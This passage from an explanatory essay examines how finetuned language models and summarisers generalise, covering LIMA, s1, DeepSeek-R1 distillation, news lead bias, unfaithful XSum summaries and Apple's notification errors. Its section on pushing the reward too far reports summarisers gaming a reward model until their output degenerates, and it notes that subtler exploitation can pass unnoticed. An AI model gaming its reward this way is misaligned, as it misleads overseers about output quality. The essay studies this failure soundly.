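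Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on only 20 unfamiliar requests. They graded the answers themselves and found that 4 failed, 7 were acceptable and 9 were excellent. In a random sample of 50 prompts, most of which resembled something in the training data, 6 answers failed. They took this as a sign that LIMA generalises well, but with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate on unfamiliar requests could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 44 per cent. The unfamiliar requests included a comedy routine and an order for a pizza, which mostly test whether the model can find a suitable form for its answer. They are weak evidence of whether a model can extract the decision from a long ruling.

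Their claim that more data stops helping also depends on the judge. When they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, its helpfulness score stayed flat, but ChatGPT assigned that score.

### More examples and better reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the question with tasks that have right and wrong answers. They finetuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for four skills: school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and answering questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

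$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, for example, ten times the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A model that solved 30 per cent of problems after 500 examples would solve about 48 per cent after 5,000 and 75 per cent after 50,000. The curve never flattens suddenly, as it would if a few hundred examples were enough, but each improvement costs far more data than the last. (The law has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.)

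They also compared the two kinds of training directly, by finetuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their judges.

| Test | Model | Correct answers (%) | Preferred by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | LIMA data | 14.7 | 84.4 |
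| School mathematics | Task data | 46.5 | 0.24 |
| Combining two facts | LIMA data | 21 | 20 |
| Combining two facts | Task data | 36 | 57 |

In mathematics, the judge almost always preferred the model that solved a third as many problems. Preference and accuracy agreed on the other task, so a preference score isn't always misleading. But a developer with only the preference scores couldn't tell whether they matched accuracy.

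To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the gains came from better reasoning. They also cite correlations between the total number of mistakes and each type of error, but these are weaker evidence than the error counts. In mathematics, the squared correlation was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors, a small difference for a handful of models. Nearly every wrong answer to a mathematics problem also contains a reasoning error, so the number of reasoning errors would closely follow the total number of mistakes anyway.

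None of these experiments tested an unseen domain. For mathematics, and for the questions that combine two facts, the training and test items came from the same collections. The programming and instruction tests came from different sources than the training data but covered the same skills. The researchers also tested the mathematics models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems made to detect memorised test items, and accuracy rose with the amount of training data in much the same way. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the problems were still school mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that how finetuning for one task affects performance on others is poorly understood.

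Their experiment with recent news comes closer to testing transfer. They collected 100 events from after the model's pretraining data ended and wrote questions that required combining each event with an older fact. For instance, a question might require identifying the artist with the most streamed song of 2023, then naming her father. All the models received the relevant event in the prompt. The base model answered 34 per cent correctly, a version finetuned on Zhou and colleagues' examples 48 per cent, and a version trained to combine older facts 71 per cent. Learning to answer in a suitable way probably explains part of the improvement, but training on combining facts seems to have added more. That gain carried over to facts that hadn't existed when the model was pretrained, although the questions took a familiar form.

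Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their results refute the claim that a few examples are always enough. They are weaker evidence against the claim that abilities come from pretraining, because a model that gets more problems right may only be using an existing ability more reliably. The base models that were best before finetuning also stayed the best at every amount of finetuning data. In a later summary, Raghavendra says that a little supervised finetuning brings out multi-step reasoning, though not always correctly, and that further examples bring modest gains and are expensive.

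### Learning from worked solutions

Since 2025, developers have been able to train a student model on a stronger model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. A reasoning model writes a long series of steps before its final answer, often including checks and corrections. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes training such a model with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed the required format, not on how the model reasoned. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

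DeepSeek then finetuned smaller models to reproduce the reasoning of R1, the finished version. These student models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), they also beat small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only solutions the student sometimes finds, while a teacher can show it solutions it would almost never produce.

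In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that far fewer examples could have a large effect. They began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out a solution to each. From these they chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Apart from 384 taken from trusted sources, they kept only questions that both their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a smaller Qwen model had got wrong. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The student had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training (26.7 per cent) and solved 15 afterwards (50.0 per cent).

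Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 worked solutions had the right answer. Since the student model improved this much from examples that were so often wrong, it probably learned a way of working more than particular mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that finetuning "just activates it", and they cite the superficial alignment hypothesis as a parallel.

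A change of habit, such as learning to check its work, can raise a model's accuracy considerably. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will solve about 60 per cent of ten-step problems. If it learns to check each step and corrects half of its errors, it will solve about 78 per cent, even though its first attempt at each step is no better. The gain is real, but it depends on the model being able to detect its mistakes. A summariser that rereads a ruling before answering can catch an outcome it misread, but rereading won't help if it can't interpret the legal term for that outcome.

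Some of *s1*'s other results complicate the idea that training only activated an existing ability. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the higher-quality part of the same pool raised AIME accuracy only to 36.7 per cent, and 1,000 chosen for variety alone didn't raise it at all, though both sets helped on easier competition problems. If any demonstration of careful reasoning could activate the ability, the choice of questions should have mattered less. But training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3 per cent, hardly more than the chosen 1,000. These comparisons are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. The confidence interval for the last comparison runs from the full set being 13 points worse than the chosen 1,000 to its being 20 points better.

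Muennighoff and colleagues also made the student reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score to 56.7 per cent. In their example, the student first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the inserted word and found three. They presented the rise in accuracy with longer reasoning as a central result. But *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same rise in models whether or not they have learned from a reasoning model, and attributes it mainly to the lower accuracy of answers whose reasoning was cut short. The rise therefore isn't evidence that the student has learned to use extra reasoning well. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers until one was short enough, instead of cutting the reasoning short, the shorter answers were more often right, perhaps because the student had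 found the correct approach at once.

### How far the 2023 result still holds

One way to compare these students is to ask what share of the gap between the starting model and the teacher each of them closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{starting model}}{\text{teacher} - \text{starting model}}$$

The table applies this to the scores that Gudibande et al. and Muennighoff et al. report. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The R1 student's starting score is that of the instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size.

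| Student and training data | Test | Start | Student | Teacher | Share closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, varied ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45 |
| LLaMA 13B, 6,000 similar questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64 |
| Qwen 32B, 1,000 Gemini solutions | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70 |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 examples from R1 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86 |
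| Qwen 32B, 800,000 examples from R1 | MATH500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77 |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 examples from R1 | GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58 |

The later results overturn the broadest reading of the 2023 paper, that imitating a stronger model improves only style. The student models closed most of the gap on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and a confident tone can't raise the score. The results also show that a student can improve a great deal from a set of examples that is tiny compared with its pretraining data.

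However, these results are consistent with a narrower reading. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works much better when the training data resemble the test, and the reasoning student models were trained on many problems of the kind used in the tests. Gudibande and colleagues had also argued that a better base model matters more than additional imitation data. The later student models both started from a stronger model and copied whole solutions, so nobody can tell from these scores alone how much of the improvement came from the worked steps.

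The R1 student also closed less of the gap on the science questions than on either mathematics test. We would expect this if a student can adopt its teacher's way of reasoning more easily than its knowledge, as the 2023 results suggested. This is weak evidence, because the tests differ in difficulty and a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another.

These benchmarks don't establish how well the students solve new problems. The AIME questions became public in early 2024, before the release of Qwen2.5, so they may have been in its pretraining data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the tests from their own training set, but couldn't remove them from the student's pretraining data. Prior exposure can't by itself explain the improvement, since the starting model had the same pretraining and solved only 8 problems. But longer reasoning may have helped the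 student recover solutions it had partly memorised. Researchers could rule this out by testing both the student and the teacher on newly written problems. If both scores fell by the same amount, the new problems might just be harder, whereas a larger fall for the student would suggest that it had copied something less general than the teacher's ability.

The science test doesn't cover unfamiliar subjects either, since the 1,000 examples in *s1* span 50 areas, including physics and biology. DeepSeek's account of its own training gives some reason for caution about whether gains carry over to other kinds of task. The first version of its reasoning model was trained only on problems with checkable answers and had limited ability to write or answer general questions, so the developers added other kinds of data.

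A developer could apply the same method to the news summariser by having a reasoning model write notes on who makes each claim in an article, which claims the article confirms, and where the main point appears. If the student learned to work this way on any document, it would have a much better chance of summarising a court ruling well. But in nearly every training example, the main point would be in the opening paragraph, so the student could learn to write convincing notes but always choose the main point from that paragraph.

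## How do finetuned summarisers behave on documents unlike their training data?

Researchers have tested finetuned summarisers on documents unlike their training data, and in one test the models did well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) finetuned language models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website, then had them summarise newspaper articles without further training.

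### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, started from models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, and used supervised finetuning to teach the models to reproduce those summaries. They then hired people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these comparisons. The loss for each comparison was

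$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the post, $y_w$ is the summary that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability, so a summary that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73 per cent chance of winning. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the summariser to earn a high value of

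$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is a penalty for summaries that have become much more probable than they were under the supervised model.

On Reddit posts, people preferred the smaller human feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. A supervised model ten times its size was preferred only 43 per cent of the time. The larger human feedback model was preferred about 65 per cent of the time, even after adjusting for summary length.

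The researchers then had people rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles on a scale from 1 to 7. The models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters, except for T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

| Source of the summary | Average rating | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted with example summaries | 4.60 | 142 |
| Supervised finetuning on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
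| Human feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Supervised finetuning on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| T5, finetuned on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| The newspapers' own summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The human feedback model was never trained to summarise news, yet it scored within 0.15 points of a model of the same size that was, and its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that finetuning teaches more than the surface features of its training data.

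Supervised finetuning on the same posts had no such effect. On news, it left the larger model slightly worse than the base model and the smaller one slightly better (4.26 against 4.11). Part of the advantage of human feedback came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries. If we apply Stiennon and colleagues' estimates of how ratings rise with length, the extra 48 characters explain between a fifth and a half of the 0.84-point difference between the two Reddit models.

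The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible for the rest. The supervised model imitated the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, while the human feedback model also benefited from thousands of hours of careful judgements. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect equally good example summaries, so nobody knows how well supervised finetuning would have transferred with better data.

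The results also depend on which domain is used for training and which for testing. News is an easy domain, as the last row of the table shows. Raters preferred an article's first three sentences to every model's summary and to the newspapers' own. Adjusting for length reduced the lead over the newspapers' summaries but didn't remove it. Copying the opening works badly on Reddit, which is one reason the researchers chose to train there. Relying on the opening would therefore have helped their models little in training, and it would have done little harm on news. The reverse is true of a summariser trained on news and then used on court rulings, because relying on the opening works well in training but badly on the new documents.

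The average ratings also hide individual errors that would worry a lawyer. One article described how an airline removed a crying toddler and her family from a flight. The larger human feedback model wrote that the airline had called the action justified. The smaller one wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", which seems to present the airline's defence as a finding. Raters gave the smaller model's summary 7 out of 7 for coherence and 4 for accuracy.

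### Pushing the reward too far

The reward model also transferred to news. The larger version matched people's preferences between news summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time. It was sensitive to meaning as well as style. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in Reddit summaries, it scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But it was less likely than people to favour an improvement that made a summary shorter.

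The researchers tested how far they could trust such a score by training several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the supervised model. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted quality kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell, until a higher reward went with a worse summary. In the most extreme case, nearly every summary became the same misspelt complaint, in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something and the writer begs for help.

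The average of the logarithm in the penalty measures how far a model has moved. It was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, which reduced its reward by 0.7 points with β = 0.05, and about 250 for the model that wrote the complaints. A developer would notice output like that at once, but milder exploitation of the reward is harder to see. A summariser that learned to write slightly longer or more confident summaries than the facts justified might appear to have improved.

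### How much news summarisers rely on the opening

In the invented example, a rule that copied an article's first sentence outscored a real summariser on news. Actual systems trained on news have shown a similar tendency. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) studied BanditSum, which summarises articles by picking sentences from them. They trained it on 287,227 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with rewards based on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

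About 70 per cent of the sentences BanditSum picked were among the first three in the article. If it had always picked the three sentences with the highest ROUGE score, only 27 per cent would have come from there.

The researchers then changed the order of the sentences. The table shows the average ROUGE scores.

| Method | Normal order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first three sentences | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
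| BanditSum, trained on normal articles | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| BanditSum, trained on shuffled articles | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 |

On normal articles, the trained system beat simple copying by only about 1 point, and it lost 13 points when the sentence order was reversed. The version trained on shuffled articles scored about 30 in every order, so the sentences still contained enough information to choose well. This suggests that the drop didn't happen only because reversed articles are harder to follow. Because the shuffled version ignored position, it scored 3 points lower on normal articles, so a developer who compared the two on an ordinary held-out test would have kept the one that relied on the opening.

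Real articles sometimes put their main points late, so Grenander and colleagues separately examined the 100 test articles whose best summary sentences came latest. On these, copying the opening scored 20.2, BanditSum 21.6, and the best possible choice of sentences 42.2. BanditSum's training had therefore closed only about 7 per cent of the gap between copying the opening and the best choice. These articles came from the same newspapers as the training data, so the held-out set already contained evidence of the failure, but too few such articles to affect the average much. Adding a training objective that encouraged the system to spread its attention through the article raised its score on them only to 22.0.

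The habit of choosing early sentences also persists on news from a different source. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports testing a sentence-picking model, trained on the same CNN and Daily Mail articles, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the important sentences are much less concentrated at the start. The model still tended to choose sentences from the first tenth of the article. A version that saw only the positions of the sentences, not their words, lost fairly little performance on CNN and Daily Mail articles but did much worse on the BBC ones.

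Systems that write their own sentences can have the same bias. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports that the output of every model it examined overlapped more with the first three sentences of the article than with the reference summaries the models were trained to imitate.

Summarisers' reliance on sentence position seems to come more from the data than from the training method. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained summarisers on news, personal stories, meetings and medical articles. According to Grenander and colleagues, shuffling the sentences of the training documents hurt performance considerably only for news. In the other domains, position was presumably a poorer guide to what belonged in a summary, so the systems didn't learn to depend on it.

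BanditSum is a weak guide to current models in one respect, because it wasn't a pretrained language model and had no broad reading ability to draw on. But the 3-point drop in score from ignoring position shows that news data can actively reward using position as a shortcut. Warstadt and colleagues' experiments on pretraining didn't test that case.

### Summaries that go beyond the article

A summariser can also fail within its own domain if it learns a bad habit from its training examples. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined systems trained on 204,045 BBC articles from XSum. XSum's makers had removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary. Such a sentence is written to introduce the story, so it often contains details missing from the rest of the article, such as a person's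 first name or the year of an election.

The researchers had three trained annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 articles from the test set. They counted a summary as unfaithful if all three marked the same word as unsupported by the article. By this standard, each of four systems produced unfaithful summaries for between 73 and 79 per cent of the articles, and 77 per cent of the BBC's own summaries were also unfaithful.

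The similarity of these figures suggests that the systems had learned from their examples to add plausible details. The journalists, however, added details from their own knowledge. In the best system, built from the pretrained model BERT, 73.1 per cent of summaries were unfaithful, and the annotators could confirm only about one in nine of these as true from outside sources. Gudibande and colleagues warned of the same problem in models that imitate ChatGPT.

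Maynez and colleagues distinguish summaries that add outside information from those that misrepresent information in the article, for example by describing a candidate for mayor as a former mayor. The systems misrepresented the article in 17 to 20 per cent of summaries, compared with 7 per cent for the BBC's sentences. Imitation of the examples can't fully explain this difference, which suggests the systems also failed to work out who did what. BERT's pretraining helped a little, but the BERT system still misrepresented the article in 16.9 per cent of cases.

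ROUGE scores were a poor guide to faithfulness, with a correlation below 0.2 with the annotators' judgements. A model trained to judge whether one text implies another did better, with a correlation of 0.43, and using it to choose among the four systems' summaries raised the share of faithful ones from 26.9 to 31.5 per cent. But Maynez and colleagues point out that a summariser could easily satisfy such a check by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always implies. Training that rewarded only faithfulness might therefore strengthen the reliance on articles' openings.

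A summariser's faithfulness depends heavily on its training data. *FEQA* (2020) reports that systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles were much more faithful than the same systems trained on XSum. Systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail learn to copy much of an article's wording. Two of the XSum systems made errors in more than half of their sentences. People also agreed less often about which XSum summaries were faithful, so errors may be harder to notice when a summary rewords the article.

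Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, tested whether habits from finetuning persist on new data. They compared two versions of BART, a pretrained language model, one finetuned on CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other on XSum. They gave both versions articles from a third news collection, each paired with either the right summary or one for a different article, and measured the average probability each version assigned to the summary's important words.

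| Finetuning data | Right article | Wrong article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail, summaries that copy the article | 0.775 | 0.085 | 0.690 |
| XSum, summaries that copy the article | 0.600 | 0.083 | 0.517 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, summaries in new words | 0.222 | 0.058 | 0.164 |
| XSum, summaries in new words | 0.198 | 0.057 | 0.141 |

Seeing the right article made less difference to the XSum model. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model relied less on the article and more on what summaries usually contain. But the evidence is mixed. With one of the three training methods they tried, this pattern disappeared for summaries in new words and reversed for summaries that copied from the article.

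To find the examples that teach this habit, they also trained a separate model to predict summaries without seeing the articles, then finetuned BART on the half of XSum whose summaries that model predicted best. The resulting summariser was less faithful than one finetuned on the other half. Given an article about a lightsaber combat class with six pupils, it wrote that hundreds of people were taking part. If a model can lower its loss by learning how summaries usually sound, training does less to make it use the article. A developer could use the separate model's predictions to find and remove such examples before finetuning.

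### One extra sentence

A document can be unlike the training data even if it comes from the same field. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, tested BRIO, then among the best finetuned summarisers, on BBC articles. The XSum version had been trained on articles without their first sentence, because that sentence had served as the summary. When Goyal and colleagues left the sentence in, as any ordinary user would, about 30 per cent of BRIO's summaries were very poor, including one that consisted only of a picture credit.

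One extra sentence from the same broadcaster caused this failure. The standard XSum test couldn't have revealed it because the test articles also lack their first sentence. The failure was easy to see once it occurred, but when the researchers removed the first sentence from the article to match BRIO's training, the new summaries looked normal and often contained factual errors.

Their main experiment compared BRIO with T0 and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. T0 had been finetuned on many tasks, including the standard summarisation collections. They simply asked GPT-3 to summarise each article in a given number of sentences. They chose 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all from 2022 so that none of the models could have seen them in training. Three people per article picked the best and worst summary. Ties were possible, so the percentages don't always add up to 100.

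| Model | Best, CNN (%) | Worst, CNN (%) | Best, BBC (%) | Worst, BBC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 20 | 56 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 30 | 29 |
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 57 | 15 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's, even though the researchers had already replaced BRIO's most obvious failures on BBC articles with better attempts. People who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. BRIO did better on CNN articles, but its summaries still relied on the article's opening and copied heavily from the text. It had learned to do this from its finetuning examples, despite its pretraining.

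Automatic scores did not match the readers' ranking. On XSum's own test articles, BRIO's ROUGE score was 41.0, about twice GPT-3's 20.6. ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, and BRIO had been trained to write summaries like them. Measures that compare a summary with the article instead of a reference did not consistently match the readers' ranking either. Some of these measures had been trained to treat the references as examples of accurate summaries.

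This result doesn't show that finetuning harms summaries. GPT-3 was far larger than BRIO and had been finetuned to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks, probably including summarisation, while BRIO's finetuning was narrow. The study therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of broader finetuning. Goyal and colleagues think a model finetuned on a large set of carefully written summaries might outperform GPT-3. Their criticism is of collections that use whatever summary-like text a news site provides.

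GPT-3 also struggled when the task required it to sort out roles. The researchers gave it an article about classified documents found at a former president's home and asked who was a defendant or under investigation. Its list included the FBI and the Department of Justice, which were conducting the investigation. A summariser that confuses investigators with suspects would do badly on court rulings, even if people like its news summaries.

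### Scientific findings made broader

By 2025, people commonly used general chat models to summarise all kinds of documents. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten such models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek, on scientific texts. Most of the 4,900 summaries collected were of 200 abstracts from leading journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles.

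They looked for summaries with broader conclusions than the original. A summary could do this in three ways: by dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; by changing the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain"; or by turning a finding into a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

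| Model | Simple request | Instruction to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking the models for accuracy made five of the six worse by this measure. A user who gave that instruction would probably have trusted the summary more, even though it had become less reliable.

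For the full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, but an odds ratio isn't a ratio of frequencies. If 25 per cent of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 62 per cent for the models, or about two and a half times as many.

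The standard is also strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" is a much smaller fault than reporting the wrong outcome of a trial, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful. They judged only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Even a small change of this kind can matter in medicine, because a doctor may apply a result to patients the trial never included.

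The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether finetuning taught the models to overgeneralise or whether they picked up the habit from the many people who exaggerate scientific results in print. Finetuning could have taught it because raters may prefer a short, general conclusion to one full of qualifications, and a reward model would then reinforce that preference. The differences between models suggest that the habit is avoidable. Claude models overgeneralised least, and Claude 2's summaries of the medical abstracts contained slightly fewer broad conclusions than the abstracts themselves.

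Another result suggests that some of the models could have kept to the original claims more often. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At a temperature of 0, when a model nearly always takes the most probable token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. The weights were the same at both settings, so at least part of the overgeneralisation came from the models' behaviour rather than a missing ability. However, the researchers could set the temperature for only some of the models. The newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, but developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so we can't infer from this how today's models behave.

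### Apple's notification summaries

The most public failure of a finetuned summariser involved much shorter texts. In 2024 Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of features for its phones and computers, one of which condenses a stack of notifications into a line or two. According to Apple's technical description from that year, the on-device model has about 3 billion parameters and uses adapters, small sets of additional weights finetuned for particular tasks such as summarising. Apple also reported that human graders rated the adapted model's summaries of emails and notifications above those of a comparable small model.

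In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary that Apple's notification summary feature had produced under the BBC's name. The summary included a false claim, which the BBC had not reported, that a man charged with murder in New York had shot himself. It combined several BBC notifications, and its other two statements were accurate. In January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It brought these summaries back later that year, with a warning that they could be wrong.

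The finetuning may have caused these mistakes. Training an adapter to produce very short, confident lines could teach the model to drop the words that show who did what, even if the underlying model could have reported this correctly. Apple could check this by giving the same notifications to the model without its adapter, with a well-chosen prompt. If the model still made the same mistakes, the adapter would be a less likely cause.

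The model may also have been too small for the task. Readers use their knowledge of a story to fill in the context, most of which a headline leaves out, and a model with 3 billion parameters may lack that knowledge. Recent news is a particular problem because the events happened after the model's pretraining. Finetuning a larger model on the same examples would show how much size matters, though that model wouldn't know about the latest events either.

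Combining several notifications also makes the task harder. A model that receives three headlines about a shooting, a war and a police raid has to keep track of who did what in each story and summarise each in a few words. Summarising the notifications one at a time would show whether combining them caused the errors. These explanations are compatible, since a small model might handle single headlines well and fail only when an adapter pushes it to compress several at once. Apple doesn't appear to have published any of these comparisons, so it may not be possible to tell from public information which cause mattered most.

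It is also unclear whether this was a failure on an unseen domain, because Apple's ratings had covered notifications. A system can earn a good average rating and still make rare but serious errors. If one summary in a thousand stated something badly false, a test of 500 summaries would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such error. A service that wrote a million summaries a day would produce about a thousand of them.

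## When does further training add an ability the model lacked?

If the small model behind Apple's notification summaries couldn't keep track of several stories at once, better example summaries would have helped only if finetuning can teach a missing ability. The evidence on whether it can is clearest for facts, because researchers can check before finetuning whether a model can state a given fact. It is much harder to show that a model lacked a reasoning ability.

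### Facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt and the randomness of the sampling. They classed the 36 per cent of facts for which the model never gave the right answer as unknown. They classed another 24 per cent as highly known, because the model's most probable answer was right under every prompt, and the rest fell between these two categories.

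They then finetuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it could answer every training question. Finetuning therefore adds facts, at least in the minimal sense that the model can repeat them when asked the same question.

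The table shows how this affected the rest of the model's knowledge. A fact is "partly known" if the base model's most probable answer was right under some prompts but not others.

| Finetuning data | All test questions, at peak (%) | All test questions, after 50 passes (%) | Highly known facts, at peak (%) | Highly known facts, after 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly known facts only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
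| Unknown facts only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got 44 per cent of the highly known questions wrong. Long training can't be the whole cause, since 50 passes over partly known facts did almost no harm. Across all their mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{known}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unknown}}{N}$$

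Here N is the number of training examples, and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4 points. On such a set, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy, though less steeply, on seven kinds of question absent from the finetuning data. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, as Gudibande and colleagues had suspected of models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Accuracy may also have fallen because teaching a model an unknown fact requires a larger correction to its outputs than bringing out a known one. Awasthi and colleagues' bound suggests that larger corrections affect other answers more.

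When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy no longer fell with longer training. With half the data relabelled, the model answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 62 per cent of those right. That is about 36 per cent of all the test questions, compared with 43 per cent for the ordinary model at its peak, so the model also declined some questions it could have answered correctly. The result fits either explanation, because one short phrase is much easier to learn than thousands of facts.

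Finetuning also made the model better at using what it partly knew. It correctly answered 60 per cent of questions about partly known facts after training on highly known facts alone, and 70 per cent after training on partly known facts, with no real loss on highly known ones. This is a gain in ability under the stricter definitions of capability, which require reliable performance, but not under Chen and colleagues' looser definition, because the base model could already give these answers under some prompts.

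The experiment used one model and short questions. A summariser has its source in front of it, so it needs fewer remembered facts.

Questions and answers may also be a poor way to teach facts. The informal note *Narrow finetuning is different* (cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes finetuning models on made-up documents that presented an invented fact as true. The models learned the fact, but sometimes mentioned it in largely unrelated conversations. Mixing ordinary text into the documents made this less common, and the models still treated the fact as true. The note gives no figures, but the results suggest that finetuning can add a fact that a model uses beyond the questions it was trained on, and that the surrounding data affect how well it does so.

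### Rules that change after training

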